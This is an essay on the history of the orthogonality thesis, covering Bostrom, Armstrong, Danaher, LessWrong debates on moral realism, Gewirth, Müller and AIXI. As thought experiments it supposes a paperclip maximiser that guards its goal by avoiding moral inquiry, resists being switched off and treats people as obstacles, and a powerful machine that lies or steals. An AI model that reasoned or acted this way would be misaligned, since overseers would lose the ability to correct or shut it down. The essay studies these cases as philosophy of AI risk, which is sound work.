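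Readers of the April thread briefly discussed the same point. Someone had parodied the careless designer who says that a self-improving AI will figure out the right goals once it is smart. Eugine_Nier asked how this differed from saying that it will figure out the true beliefs. The user komponisto replied that being smart implies having true beliefs but not the right goals. Armstrong answered that factual and moral beliefs are different and that people investigate them by very different methods. A realist could agree about the methods and still expect a superintelligence to be good at both.

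In 2012 Danaher had counted only two defences besides the Humean one, and had mentioned this reply in passing as a curiosity. By 2014 he listed it separately and found it more interesting than Bostrom's appeal to strong desires. He compared it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps genes to survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes do this as well as true ones. Similarly, an agent might get what it wants without true beliefs on every subject. Danaher noted that Plantinga's argument is contested, and that human designers would presumably try to give their machines accurate beliefs. But Bostrom was claiming only that high intelligence need not bring true beliefs in the domains we might like, and Danaher thought this "a harder claim to defeat".

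Bostrom could have strengthened the reply with a point he makes later in the paper but does not apply to moral facts. When he discusses instrumental goals, he says that an agent will tend to seek knowledge that helps it reach its final goals, may be indifferent to other knowledge, and might even want to remain ignorant of certain facts.

A contributor to *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* proposed accepting that moral truths might exist and arguing that an AI would deliberately avoid learning them. In the user Armok_GoB's version, the AI reasons that if it thought about morality, it would stop wanting to make paperclips and fewer would exist, so it had better not think about morality. Another reader recognised a favourite forum example, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die.

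TheAncientGeek objected that an agent can't know in advance what a line of thought will do to it, so it must either give up improving itself or take the chance. Armok_GoB answered that the agent could run any moral inquiry in an isolated process and shut the process down if its values began to shift. TheAncientGeek granted that somebody could build so cautious a machine, but said that everyone already knew people could build unfriendly machines on purpose, and that the worry was about a machine whose makers meant well. That is a fair complaint about the example's practical value, but the example still works as a defence of the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that such a machine is possible.

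### A mind without beliefs or desires

Bostrom finally suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system "so alien" that it contains nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires. The second and third premises describe an agent that has beliefs, so they might not apply to such a system. He says the orthogonality thesis would then hold if people could build the system to pursue any given final goal.

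Danaher objected that this last sentence mostly restates the orthogonality thesis, and he seems right. An opponent who doubts that a superintelligence could pursue any given goal will doubt it of alien systems too. It is also hard to describe the system without giving it beliefs again. To plan, it needs some internal record of how the world is and what its actions would cause, and that record serves many of the functions of human beliefs. In 2014 Danaher said he had nothing to say about this reply. He found such a machine hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what counts as an analogue of a belief, but he supposed it was possible.

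### Danaher's other objections

Danaher's broader complaint was that Bostrom gives no positive argument for the thesis. Bostrom defends it against objections, presumably hoping that surviving them will make it look more plausible, and Danaher thought none of the defences was detailed enough. Armstrong's project was meant to fill this gap.

Danaher's harshest criticism was of Bostrom's use of Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Bostrom allows that the man may be irrational but denies that he must be unintelligent. Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". If the example shows anything, he argued, it shows that people with great skill at prediction and planning could not sustain such indifference. He guessed that it would clash with their other desires, or with their beliefs about their own future existence. He did not claim to know this, and thought nobody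 would know whether a superintelligence could be indifferent in this way until somebody built one.

Danaher's objection is weaker against immoral goals than against strange preferences like the one in Parfit's example, where a man does not care about pain on a future Tuesday until the day comes. A paperclip maximiser does not have to plan around its own changes of mind the way Parfit's man does. For the objection to apply to it, Danaher would need to identify some other conflict between its goal and skilled planning, and he does not propose one.

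Bostrom concedes that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations, and that a system may need some intelligence before we can say it has motivations at all. Danaher reasonably asks why, if goals and intelligence can be incompatible at the low end of the scale, they can't also be incompatible at the high end. One answer is that the low-end exceptions come from a lack of capacity, and a superintelligence has plenty of capacity. Bostrom's remaining exception does involve high intelligence, since a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. But such a mind would lose its intelligence by acting on its goal, and nothing in the example suggests that intelligence would make it see that the goal was bad.

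Danaher also sketches an alternative route to the thesis. Education encourages people to question their assumptions, and if nihilism is true, a superintelligence might come to see all its projects as contingent and open to doubt. It would then have no ultimate goal but could have any non-ultimate one, which he says presumably amounts to the same thing. This seems doubtful, because a non-ultimate goal is a means to something else, and a complete nihilist would have no further goal for it to serve.

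One of his readers quoted a passage with a similar theme from Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, in which a computer crosses an "axiological threshold," can question every principle that people have instilled in it, and becomes a philosopher. A moral realist could understandably expect the same of a real computer.

Finally, Danaher observed that Bostrom's warning about superintelligence might not need the orthogonality thesis. The warning also relies on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources. Even if all superintelligences shared a final goal, they could still take dangerous steps to achieve it. Danaher made an exception if they converged on moral beliefs, because that might guarantee friendliness.

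### Which moral views the thesis excludes

Bostrom words his replies cautiously. He writes that the thesis "could still be true" if an agent lacked a moral faculty, and that it would "suffice to assume" that some desires are strong enough. He shows that the thesis is compatible with several views about morality but does not try to show that any of them is correct. A Humean can accept it, and so can someone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate weakly or that only beings with a special faculty can grasp moral truths.

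Some realists will reject the third premise for their own reasons. A reader of the April thread cited the philosopher Jonathan Dancy for the point that naturalism gives reasons, independent of Hume, to suspect that moral beliefs need not motivate. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts. If "wrong" meant something like "causes needless suffering", a machine could know that an act was wrong, just as it could know that an act was noisy, without being motivated to avoid it.

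A realist who accepts all four premises, and thinks they hold for every possible highly intelligent mind, cannot accept the orthogonality thesis. Arbital describes a similar position, "universalist moral internalism", as the view that what is right must motivate any entity that understands it, and says that orthogonality flatly contradicts this view. Bostrom appears to disagree, since he says the thesis could be true even if there are intrinsically motivating moral facts.

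The disagreement is about what it takes to understand morality. Bostrom's agent isn't motivated by moral facts because it doesn't fully comprehend them. Arbital describes a paperclip maximiser that can predict with extreme accuracy everything humans will say and think about what is right. It treats the claim that even this machine doesn't "truly understand" morality as a way of protecting internalism by redefinition. One of Bostrom's main defences of the thesis therefore appears on Arbital's page as an evasion that opponents of the thesis could use. The two can agree on what the machine would do. But Bostrom's reply is only a verbal point unless someone says what comprehension involves beyond that predictive skill, and he does not.

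In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. He reports one argument for this view from Vincent C. Müller and his co-author Cannon. They argue that humans can evaluate their goals and reconsider them if they turn out to be unreasonable or morally indefensible, so a superintelligence presumably could too.

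Bostrom's paper contains a possible answer. He writes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, but that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Members of the reading group argued over an imagined case that tests this idea. A man of very limited understanding wants little besides food, sleep and physical pleasure, but has a faint wish to become more than he is. Magic then turns him into a genius. One reader asked whether he would still want only those few things. Another replied that he must have had other goals all along and had been unable to begin pursuing them. On that reading, he learned what he already wanted, while on the first reader's view, learning gave him new final goals, as Müller and Cannon's argument requires. The story fits both readings, as do most real cases of people changing their minds about how to live.

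In his 2014 post, Danaher found little difference between the arguments in Bostrom's article and those in the book. He was still inclined to believe some version of the motivating-belief objection, but accepted that it was uncertain, since there are decent objections to both moral realism and internalism. He concluded that, given the stakes, people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. Simple arithmetic supports this advice, since someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about 41 per cent. Realists may fairly object that the premises are not independent, but few people would want to risk their safety on that objection.

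### What Bostrom took from Yudkowsky and the forum

Bostrom's reference list contains two works by Yudkowsky and no LessWrong posts. One, a 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is the source of the passage on pulp magazine covers. Bostrom co-edited that book, so he did not need a forum to find the chapter. He cites the other, a 2011 conference paper, in the footnote on how hard it may be to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also cites manuscripts by Carl Shulman and Peter de Blanc that the Singularity Institute had issued or hosted. The people he thanks include Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the institute and wrote often on LessWrong. The record of the printed article has the same references and acknowledgements as the copy on Bostrom's website.

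Bostrom uses Shulman's and de Blanc's manuscripts in notes on why an agent might alter its own goals, not in his discussion of whether moral beliefs motivate. There he cites the academic philosophers Smith, Lewis, Sinhababu and Parfit.

Other parts of the paper resemble forum writing without citing it. Bostrom opens with a space of all possible minds in which humans form a small, tight cluster, much as Yudkowsky had done in his blog posts. He also puts the phrase "optimization process" in quotation marks, as though borrowing it, but gives no source. Paul Crowley used the same phrase in the April thread, but his comment came too late to be Bostrom's source. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their final goals from change matches the story of Gandhi and the pill, but he credits the general idea of such instrumental goals to two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro.

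## Moral realism in Armstrong's paper: from silence to a stated exclusion

Bostrom answered moral realists by granting much of what they believe and arguing that the orthogonality thesis could still be true. Armstrong at first tried not to mention them. The words "moral realism" do not appear in the body of his 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*. He uses "metaethics", the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, only once. He writes that people who expect superintelligences to converge on the same goals often assume a particular metaethical theory, and he cites an essay by Jonatas Müller.

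Armstrong left moral realism out on purpose. One commenter on the draft told him that the paper would be stronger if it explained why philosophers might expect convergence. In a society of similar people, each much weaker than the whole, the commenter suggested, ideas that treat everyone alike may spread most easily. The golden rule would then spread more easily than a rule that gives one named person the vote. Philosophers who have seen human moralities converge in this way might expect the same of other minds. Armstrong replied that he was avoiding this argument because philosophers would get defensive if he even mentioned moral realism. He hoped to "skirt the issue" by using narrower terms, above all "efficiency" in place of "rationality".

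Another commenter, probably Wei Dai, asked whether a realist wouldn't notice the contradiction and get defensive anyway, and invited Armstrong to write out the thoughts he hoped such a reader would have. Armstrong imagined a realist who still believes that all rational beings will be moral, but now worries that an AI, "while efficient, may not end up being rational". This reader could keep every philosophical conviction and still take the danger seriously. But the plan depended on the reader accepting that an AI could be efficient without being rational.

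Wei Dai, if it was him, then asked why Armstrong didn't argue directly for that modest worry. The draft calls convergence "very unlikely", and the questioner thought readers might dismiss an overstated claim or be too busy attacking it to consider a weaker one. Armstrong felt the stronger claim might work better.

Armstrong did change his mind about staying silent on moral realism. "Actually scratch that and reverse it", he told a commenter, adding that he had found a nice way to implement their idea. This was probably the commenter who wanted him to explain why philosophers expect convergence, since Armstrong had turned down the advice to weaken his claim. In the final text he followed the suggestion only partly, naming people who expect intelligent machines to be moral but saying little about why the view appeals to them.

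### The arguments Armstrong had heard

When Armstrong said he couldn't write the hostile referee's report a commenter had asked for, the commenter persisted. Armstrong had posted about paraconsistent logic, which lets people reason from contradictory premises without having to accept every possible conclusion. The commenter told him to use it by assuming moral realism and attacking his own paper. Armstrong replied that it wasn't that simple, because he couldn't work out exactly what he would be defending. He said the proposition kept shifting during arguments, and any defence he wrote would be either a caricature or too weak.

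Another commenter, almost certainly TheOtherDave, suggested a psychological explanation for belief in moral realism. People seem to judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it, and they may judge moral claims the same way. A parent can instantly imagine how bad it would feel if a tiger ate the children, so the badness seems an obvious fact. The commenter expected this confidence to weaken in people who consider cases where their moral judgements surprise them. Armstrong pointed out that philosophers are extremely fond of such cases. He was "really torn", because people who seemed very good at reasoning held positions that made no sense to him. He kept telling himself that they were probably right, but their justifications convinced him less the more of them he read.

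TheOtherDave asked him to summarise one of these positions as charitably as he could. Armstrong chose the view that there are objective moral truths that would compel any rational being who understood them. He listed the main arguments he had met for it:

1. Philosophers play around with the meaning of "rationality" until, for example, any rational being must realise that its own pleasure is no more valid than anyone else's.
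2. Human values converge.
3. Societies have become morally better, so there must be some scale on which to measure the improvement.
4. Individuals make better moral decisions after long thought than when they were young and naive, so there must be a scale for that too.
5. Philosophers define "truth-apt", which means able to be true or false, in ways that struck Armstrong, by his own account uncharitably, as word games.
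6. Some ways of making decisions are demonstrably worse than others, so there must be better ways of reasoning about morality and, finally, a single best way.

Armstrong's summary combines moral realism with a claim about motivation, and elsewhere in the discussion he admitted that he was using "moral realists" very broadly. Agreement among humans, or moral progress, could at most show that moral truths exist and that people can discover them. Moral progress is also doubtful evidence that such truths exist, since people who judge history by their present values usually find that it has moved towards those values.

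The last argument on the list starts from the money pump, a series of trades like the one that could exploit Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea would keep paying a trader to swap one for another until her money ran out. Armstrong accepted that such preferences are worse than consistent ones. He did not accept the final step, which he said people usually leave unstated, that there must be one best way of reasoning. Even without that objection, the argument would not help a realist much against a paperclip maximiser, whose preferences are consistent.

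In December 2013, in the discussion under *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a commenter who was almost certainly Armstrong returned to this argument and tried to build the best case for realism he could. He wrote that an agent can't have completely unconstrained preferences and still be consistent in ways that feel natural, and that some decision theories further limit how it should deal with copies of itself. There might also be one decent way for agents with different preferences to negotiate, though he said that he and others had long tried and failed to find it. A realist could then "squint really hard" and hope that more work of this kind would leave only a small set of acceptable preferences. His opponent, who was probably TheAncientGeek, replied that this was fair enough, but not as fair as reading and commenting on an actual moral realist.

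### Moral facts and physical facts

TheOtherDave also thought most of the listed arguments were nonsense, but as an exercise he tried to defend realism by comparing moral facts with physical ones. He argued that people believe in physical objects such as rocks partly because they get more well-being for less effort when they act as though those objects exist. He then introduced an imaginary realist called Sam, who considers the case for moral facts equally good because humans also do better with less effort when they act as though certain moral facts hold.

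Armstrong accepted the argument about physical objects but not the comparison. He found Sam's reasoning interesting, and it reminded him a little of Pascal's advice to act as if you believe in God because you will be better off. He also noted that even if Sam's argument supported realism, it would not show that all agents converge on one ethics, so Sam had "no grounds to disbelieve orthogonality".

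This was a good reply. Humans who lie and steal tend to suffer for it because the people around them are about as powerful and can punish them. A machine far stronger than everyone around it might lose nothing by lying or stealing.

TheOtherDave then gave Sam a bolder claim. Any two sufficiently intelligent and rational systems will reach the same beliefs about rocks and quarks, because they live in the same physical world and the same beliefs serve both best. Sam expects them to agree about morality for the same reason. Armstrong had two objections. First, people broadly agree on physical facts, and modern physics has built on its past, so Newton's theory survives as an approximation to a better one. He saw no comparable agreement about moral facts. Second, people have established what counts as evidence for a physical theory, and have partly separated it from the fact that everyone believes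 the theory. He asked what would count as evidence for a moral theory.

In response, TheOtherDave compared today's moral realist to someone who believed in physical objects before the Enlightenment. Physical theories were confused then and nobody had a precise notion of evidence, but if you had asked a hundred people whether something was a rock or a glass of milk, nearly all would have given the same answer. TheOtherDave argued that nearly all of a hundred people today would likewise agree about whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person, allowing for some "weirdness" in the answers. When another reader suggested that answers to moral questions might contain too much weirdness to dismiss, TheOtherDave conceded that this was possible.

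Armstrong's objections count against Sam's confidence, but disagreement can shrink once people find a good method, as it did in physics. The objections also concern only what a machine would believe, not what would motivate it. Armstrong said he had no idea whether real moral realists thought like Sam, but he could now imagine himself in that position. TheOtherDave suspected that moral realists think in many different ways.

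### What the final text says about realism

In the final text of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says it should be "immediately apparent" that the thesis is related to arguments about moral realism. He then declines to discuss the "fertile and extensive literature" on it and gives two reasons.

One reason for the exclusion is that moral realism is contentious. Philosophers disagree about what it means and whether it is true, and nobody can currently settle the matter by observation. Armstrong describes his question as mainly empirical, because he wants to know which motivations people could code into an AI. He calls the theoretical disagreement "highly problematic" for that purpose.

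When Armstrong posted *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong, one reader could not tell what "problematic" meant here and wondered whether it was a polite word for "useless". The reader suggested saying instead that people can settle the empirical question without resolving the theoretical one. This wording is clearer, but it claims more than Armstrong had shown. If moral truths exist and compel every mind clever enough to understand them, then some motivations are impossible to code into a superintelligence, and the answer to the empirical question depends on the theoretical one. Nobody could run the experiment in 2013, so Armstrong had to rely on thought experiments about machines that did not exist, and a realist can dispute what those machines would do.

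Armstrong's other reason is that approaching the problem through computing might reveal something new about moral realism. He writes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. By studying artificial systems of increasing efficiency, researchers might learn which kinds of agents are "susceptible to moral realism arguments."

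Any realist will agree about the trigger, because it understands nothing, but many will disagree about the bomb. Armstrong leaves the question open, so the example isn't evidence for either side. It is useful because it prompts realists to say what a machine would need, besides better aim and planning, for the deaths to matter to it.

Armstrong also changed his citations. In the draft, he cited only Müller's essay for the view that AIs will converge on a particular morality. In the final text, he moved that essay to a footnote and named Kornai, Gewirth and Waser in the introduction. He could hardly have cited Kornai's paper in the draft, because he dates it to a conference held in Oxford some months later, in the winter of 2012. Waser's paper, which proposes a universal system of ethics as a way to make AI safe, had been available since 2008.

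As Armstrong reports it, Waser's view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis because it allows for an AI that starts without the mild constraints, or one that somebody prevents from changing. Gewirth's claim covers every agent, so it allows no such exceptions.

### Gewirth's proof

Gewirth tries to show that any agent contradicts itself if it denies that other agents have rights. He reasons from the agent's own point of view, asking at each stage what it has to accept:

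1. An agent acts for some purpose, so it must regard that purpose as good. This means only that it wants the thing enough to act.
2. It cannot successfully pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, which include control over its own behaviour and the basic conditions it needs in order to act.
3. It must therefore regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods and hold that it must have them.
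4. It must claim a right to them. If it denied having this right, it would have to accept that others may take its freedom and well-being away, which contradicts its judgement that it must have them.
5. It must base this claim simply on being an agent with purposes. If it gave a narrower ground, such as its great intelligence, it would have to accept that it would have no right without that intelligence. But it would still be an agent then, and would still have to claim the right.
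6. A sufficient ground for one agent's right is a sufficient ground for every other agent's. It must therefore accept that all agents with purposes have rights to freedom and well-being, and act accordingly.

Gewirth's argument concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency. Armstrong's choice of words does little to avoid this argument, because Gewirth begins with an agent that has a purpose and needs certain means to achieve it, and an efficient agent in Armstrong's sense fits that description. Gewirth also doesn't begin by assuming that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants, so Armstrong's reasons for avoiding the literature on moral realism don't explain why he leaves this argument unexamined. Armstrong refers readers to a summary by the philosopher E. M. Adams and moves on to his own case for the thesis without saying which step he rejects.

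The step to a claim of right is the most doubtful one. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity, working hardware and nobody switching it off. It can want people not to switch it off, and take precautions in case they try, without believing that they have a duty to leave it running. It can treat someone who reaches for the switch as an obstacle without thinking that the person is wronging it. Gewirth says that if the machine claims no right, it has to accept that others may switch it off. But it accepts only that no rule forbids them, which is consistent with its judgement that it must keep running to make paperclips.

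Without a claim of right, the last step has little support. The machine can agree that every other agent also needs freedom and has reason to defend it, without concluding that it should leave them alone. A defender of Gewirth could answer that an agent cannot be indifferent to interference and so must demand that others refrain. That is true, but the demand could be a threat, like a robber's, rather than a claim that others owe the agent anything.

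Even a sound proof that an agent who ignores the rights of others holds contradictory views would not determine how a machine behaves. A realist would still have to explain why a superintelligence couldn't continue to hold those particular views, since the contradiction might never interfere with a goal such as making paperclips.

### Müller's case from good and bad feelings

Müller offered a different positive argument in a comment under the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, where he also linked to a defence of moral realism he had written in another LessWrong discussion, *Questions for Moral Realists*. He reasoned that if anything could be fundamentally valuable, nothing would be, because value requires a difference between better and worse. He concluded that something must stay constant wherever there is genuine value. He thought this constant was conscious experience, since nothing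 that happens in a wholly unconscious part of the universe matters in itself. People's tastes differ, but he compared their brains to labyrinths whose different paths all lead to good or bad feelings.

The opening step of Müller's argument shows at most that each agent needs some ranking, not that all agents share a value. A paperclip maximiser distinguishes better from worse because it ranks worlds with more paperclips above worlds with fewer.

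His March 2013 post, *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, relies more on certainty. Müller argues that everything people know about the outside world could be an illusion, because they might be living in a simulation. He holds that they can't be wrong in this way about their own experiences, and that they feel directly that good feelings are good and bad ones bad. He concludes that these are the only properly justified values and that any others are errors. He adds that personal identity is an illusion, so a superintelligence would have no reason to favour its own feelings over those of humans, animals or aliens.

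A commenter called Carl, probably the Carl Shulman whose manuscript Bostrom cites, found the post hard to follow and reconstructed its argument as follows. Pleasure and pain motivate minds organised around them, and people's differing desires are all ways of gaining pleasure or avoiding pain. Intelligent reflection would therefore lead an agent to pursue its own pleasure. The agent would then realise that there is no lasting self to favour, and would end up trying to maximise everyone's pleasure. Müller accepted this summary but preferred "good and bad feelings" to "pleasure and pain", which he considered too narrow.

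Carl asked why anyone should adopt this standard. He argued that if other desires are errors because they don't maximise pleasure, someone could equally call every activity that doesn't maximise reproduction an error by the standard of evolution. He also observed that people directly feel anger and a sense of fairness. Müller replied that these feelings are real but refer to an outside world, which a person may be mistaken about. In his example, a man who kisses a woman can't be sure she isn't just computer data, but he knows the kiss felt good.

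Carl then pointed out that an organism directly experiences only its own pleasure and pain, which seems to favour selfishness. Müller partly agreed. He wrote that if an agent is completely certain of its own feelings and 95 per cent certain that others have feelings, it might value its own about 5 per cent more.

This appeal to certainty creates a serious difficulty when the agent is a machine. Carl noted that people already write programs whose preferences concern a model of their surroundings and involve no equivalent of pleasure. Müller allowed that people could build machines without feelings. Such a machine would have to infer from living creatures and their culture that good and bad feelings exist, or perhaps deduce it from scratch. If it failed, it might reject moral realism and have "no logical reason to act one way or another". The kind of machine that worries people could therefore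 know that humans call pain bad but would lack the direct experience that was supposed to make these values certain.

Another commenter asked Müller which parts of the program would fail if somebody simply built a robot that used its own viewpoint and tried to maximise paperclips. Müller never identified one. He said that such a robot was possible, but that this was a matter of practical implementation, which his post was not about. He argued that a general superintelligence would surpass humans in philosophy too, and would not choose paperclips for itself because that would be "terribly stupid, philosophically".

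Müller also challenged readers to defend a value that did not reduce to good and bad feelings. One reader answered that he wanted to know more about the future, although he expected little use or pleasure from knowing. He was willing to listen to any argument against this desire but was quite certain that none would make him give it up.

Müller concedes at the end of the post that humans who are not superintelligent might force a superintelligent system to behave unethically, which he says is apparently the gravest existential risk people face. He says that the thesis is fundamentally mistaken about superintelligences but "might be practically realized" by human agents. If so, a superintelligence could still be dangerous because of its builders' mistakes, which is close to the warning Armstrong and Bostrom wanted people to hear.

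### Whether realism and orthogonality conflict

In November 2013 another LessWrong member asked why anyone would think that moral realism and the orthogonality thesis were at odds. The member, who was interested in the philosophy of religion, said theists would love to argue that because moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent being would also be good. The argument would help them answer the philosopher Stephen Law, who asks why believing in a good god is any more reasonable than believing in an evil one, but they mostly don't try it. The member also found it easy to imagine a being that knew everything else but had a horrible blind spot about morality.

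One reader replied that realism conflicts with the orthogonality thesis only when combined with the familiar premises about moral knowledge and motivation. Another suspected that the confusion came from people who reject realism. Some of them are non-cognitivists, who hold that moral statements express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs. On that view, no discovery could prove a machine's goals false, so the thesis seems to follow, and these people may assume that a realist has to deny it. Someone else noted that non-cognitivism does not guarantee the thesis, because a non-cognitivist could consistently think that greater intelligence makes attitudes converge.

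A third reader complained that people used "moral realism" in contradictory ways and proposed that everyone stop using the term. *Questions for Moral Realists* has a better solution, which is to separate the three claims the term covers. The first is that statements such as "murder is wrong" refer to something real. The second is that there is only one true moral standard. The third is that this standard is rationally binding, so anyone who ignores it is irrational.

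Only the claim that morality is rationally binding threatens the orthogonality thesis, and some people who believe in one true morality reject that claim. The user Alicorn, replying to the post, held that morality follows from the existence of persons and their rights, and would apply to any alien who was a person. But Alicorn didn't think rationality requires caring about morality, and held that someone could be perfectly prudent without being moral. A paperclip maximiser would be no problem for this kind of realist, who could condemn its actions without expecting to persuade it.

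By December 2013 Armstrong was saying much the same, if he was the commenter under *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*. He wrote that the thesis can be true even if most variants of moral realism are true, though he thought it cast suspicion on many of the intuitions behind the stronger variants. He placed the burden of proof on realists, and thought it a bad sign that many people are more certain of what the moral facts are than of why those facts are objective. His opponent answered that neither side should be treated as the default, and that people can hold true beliefs too dogmatically. But he or she agreed that neither view refutes the other, and said that the question depends on moral motivation.

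Later realists have differed over how much follows from their view. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives an argument close to Müller's, that a superintelligence would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and, if really rational, would pursue it. The author is about 85 per cent confident in realism but puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50 per cent. If realism ruled out the thesis, that chance could be at most about 15 per cent, so the author must give at least about a 35 per cent chance to both being true.

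*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* takes the harder line stated in its title. Its author argues much as Danaher did, and concludes that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. This tendency does not contradict Bostrom, but the author's target is a weaker version of the thesis that Armstrong added to his final text, which holds that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have.

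Read strictly, this weaker version is still about which goals are possible, and a tendency towards moral behaviour would leave every goal possible. But Armstrong also wanted it to support a practical conclusion. In the abstract of *General purpose intelligence*, he says that people cannot presume an agent will be moral just because they know it is highly intelligent. If realism made moral behaviour very likely in superintelligent agents, people could presume this, despite possible exceptions. Armstrong can leave the literature on realism aside when he argues that an immoral superintelligence could exist, provided his constructions work, but to support his advice about what to presume, he needs some answer to the realists who think one would be rare.

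## Agents that could exist in theory: excluded goals and the correction about AIXI

Armstrong builds his positive case in stages, starting with agents that could exist only in theory, then machines of human ability, and finally superintelligences that people might design. In the first stage he asks only whether, for any given goal, some highly capable agent with that goal is possible.

He begins by conceding that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because a few goals clearly can't go with every level of intelligence. He therefore defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. It covers only highly intelligent agents because people can always make an agent stupider. Its wording is the same in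 the draft and the final text of *General purpose intelligence*.

### The goals Armstrong rules out

Armstrong's most technical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. If we treat an agent's reasoning as such a system, the agent wants to prove something that even its more intelligent version could not. It might try to become that version, but the goal would then refer to a still more intelligent one, with a new statement to prove.

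In a footnote to the final text, Armstrong says that an intelligence can have even a logically impossible goal, so the trouble can't simply be that the goal is out of reach. His example is finding a disproof, within classical logic, of *modus ponens*, the rule that lets people infer B from "A" and "if A then B". The agent would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which Armstrong says mathematicians have occasionally attempted. By the same reasoning, an agent could want to prove the Gödel statement and keep failing. That goal differs because its content changes whenever the agent's intelligence does.

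Other goals refer to intelligence more plainly, such as "I want to be an idiot!" Much like Bostrom, Armstrong says that such an agent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and he adds that it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. He also excludes the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be an idiot, though that case is less clear because a clever agent might impress them by pretending to be one. The exclusion is also broader than necessary, since it removes the goal of being as intelligent as possible, which a superintelligence could easily have.

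The other exclusion concerns size. If it takes five planets' worth of material to describe a goal, or if an agent needs years to check what its goal is, Armstrong says the agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. (The check takes five years in the draft and twenty in the final text.)

One commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* thought that size rules out far more goals than Armstrong's examples suggest. If a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many finite descriptions, so any language can express only a vanishingly small minority of them. The commenter thought that Armstrong was really defending an "Upscalability thesis", the claim that if an agent with some goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This version would have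 suited Armstrong's purpose well, because it starts from goals that some agent could hold, but he kept his own.

None of these exclusions involves morality, so they don't directly help a moral realist. But the same commenter saw how a realist could use them. On the commenter's reading, people who reject the thesis believe that most goals are inconsistent with high intelligence in the same way as wanting to be stupider, but less obviously. Armstrong's exclusions show that such inconsistencies exist, though a realist would still have to find one in a goal like making paperclips.

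### From an ideal agent to seven impossibility claims

Armstrong's main example of an ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives some sensory input and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its inputs so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average reward across these programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes AIXI as a Bayesian agent (one that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability) that maximises expected future rewards, discounted so that later ones count for less. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

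In the draft, Armstrong treats any goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function. He says even a morality of strict rules fits this description, because a utility function can assign 1 to an agent that always makes the correct decision and 0 to any other. He writes that AIXI works with any utility function and reaches its goals better than any other agent, up to a finite constant. He concludes that the thesis "seems trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case.

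AIXI can't exist in our universe, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. Suppose a super-agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, has the goal G and designs an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. It would design the most effective one that physics allows. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because if the design works, the AI it describes could exist.

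A super-agent can find a good design for an agent with the goal G only if such a design is possible. Someone who thinks that no highly capable agent could have this goal will expect the super-agent to search every design and find only mediocre ones.

Armstrong answers that this person has to accept a great deal. To deny the orthogonality thesis, he says, is to hold that for some goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
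2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with great resources and a strong motivation to achieve G could not achieve it. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
5. The same is true of any alien society.
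6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce a highly efficient real-world intelligence that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce one either.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and admits that the later ones all derive from the first and illustrate how strong it is, so they are not seven separate difficulties for his opponent. A physicist could make a similar list about perpetual motion machines: no society could build one in a million years, no alien could, and no process of evolution could produce one. These claims all sound extreme, but they are all true because of the same law of nature. A realist who believes that great intelligence always leads to moral motivation thinks there is a comparable law about minds. The list is a good reason to ask for evidence of that law, but it is not evidence against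 it.

In the draft, Armstrong wrote after the list that until someone produced such a G, with strong arguments that it met these conditions, "we can assume the Orthogonality statement established in the theoretical case". He dropped this sentence from the final version and added that claim 4 seems to contradict everything we know about human nature. As worded, though, claim 4 is true of some goals that an agent could have. For example, an agent could aim to disprove *modus ponens* within classical logic, which no society could do, however motivated, if classical logic is consistent.

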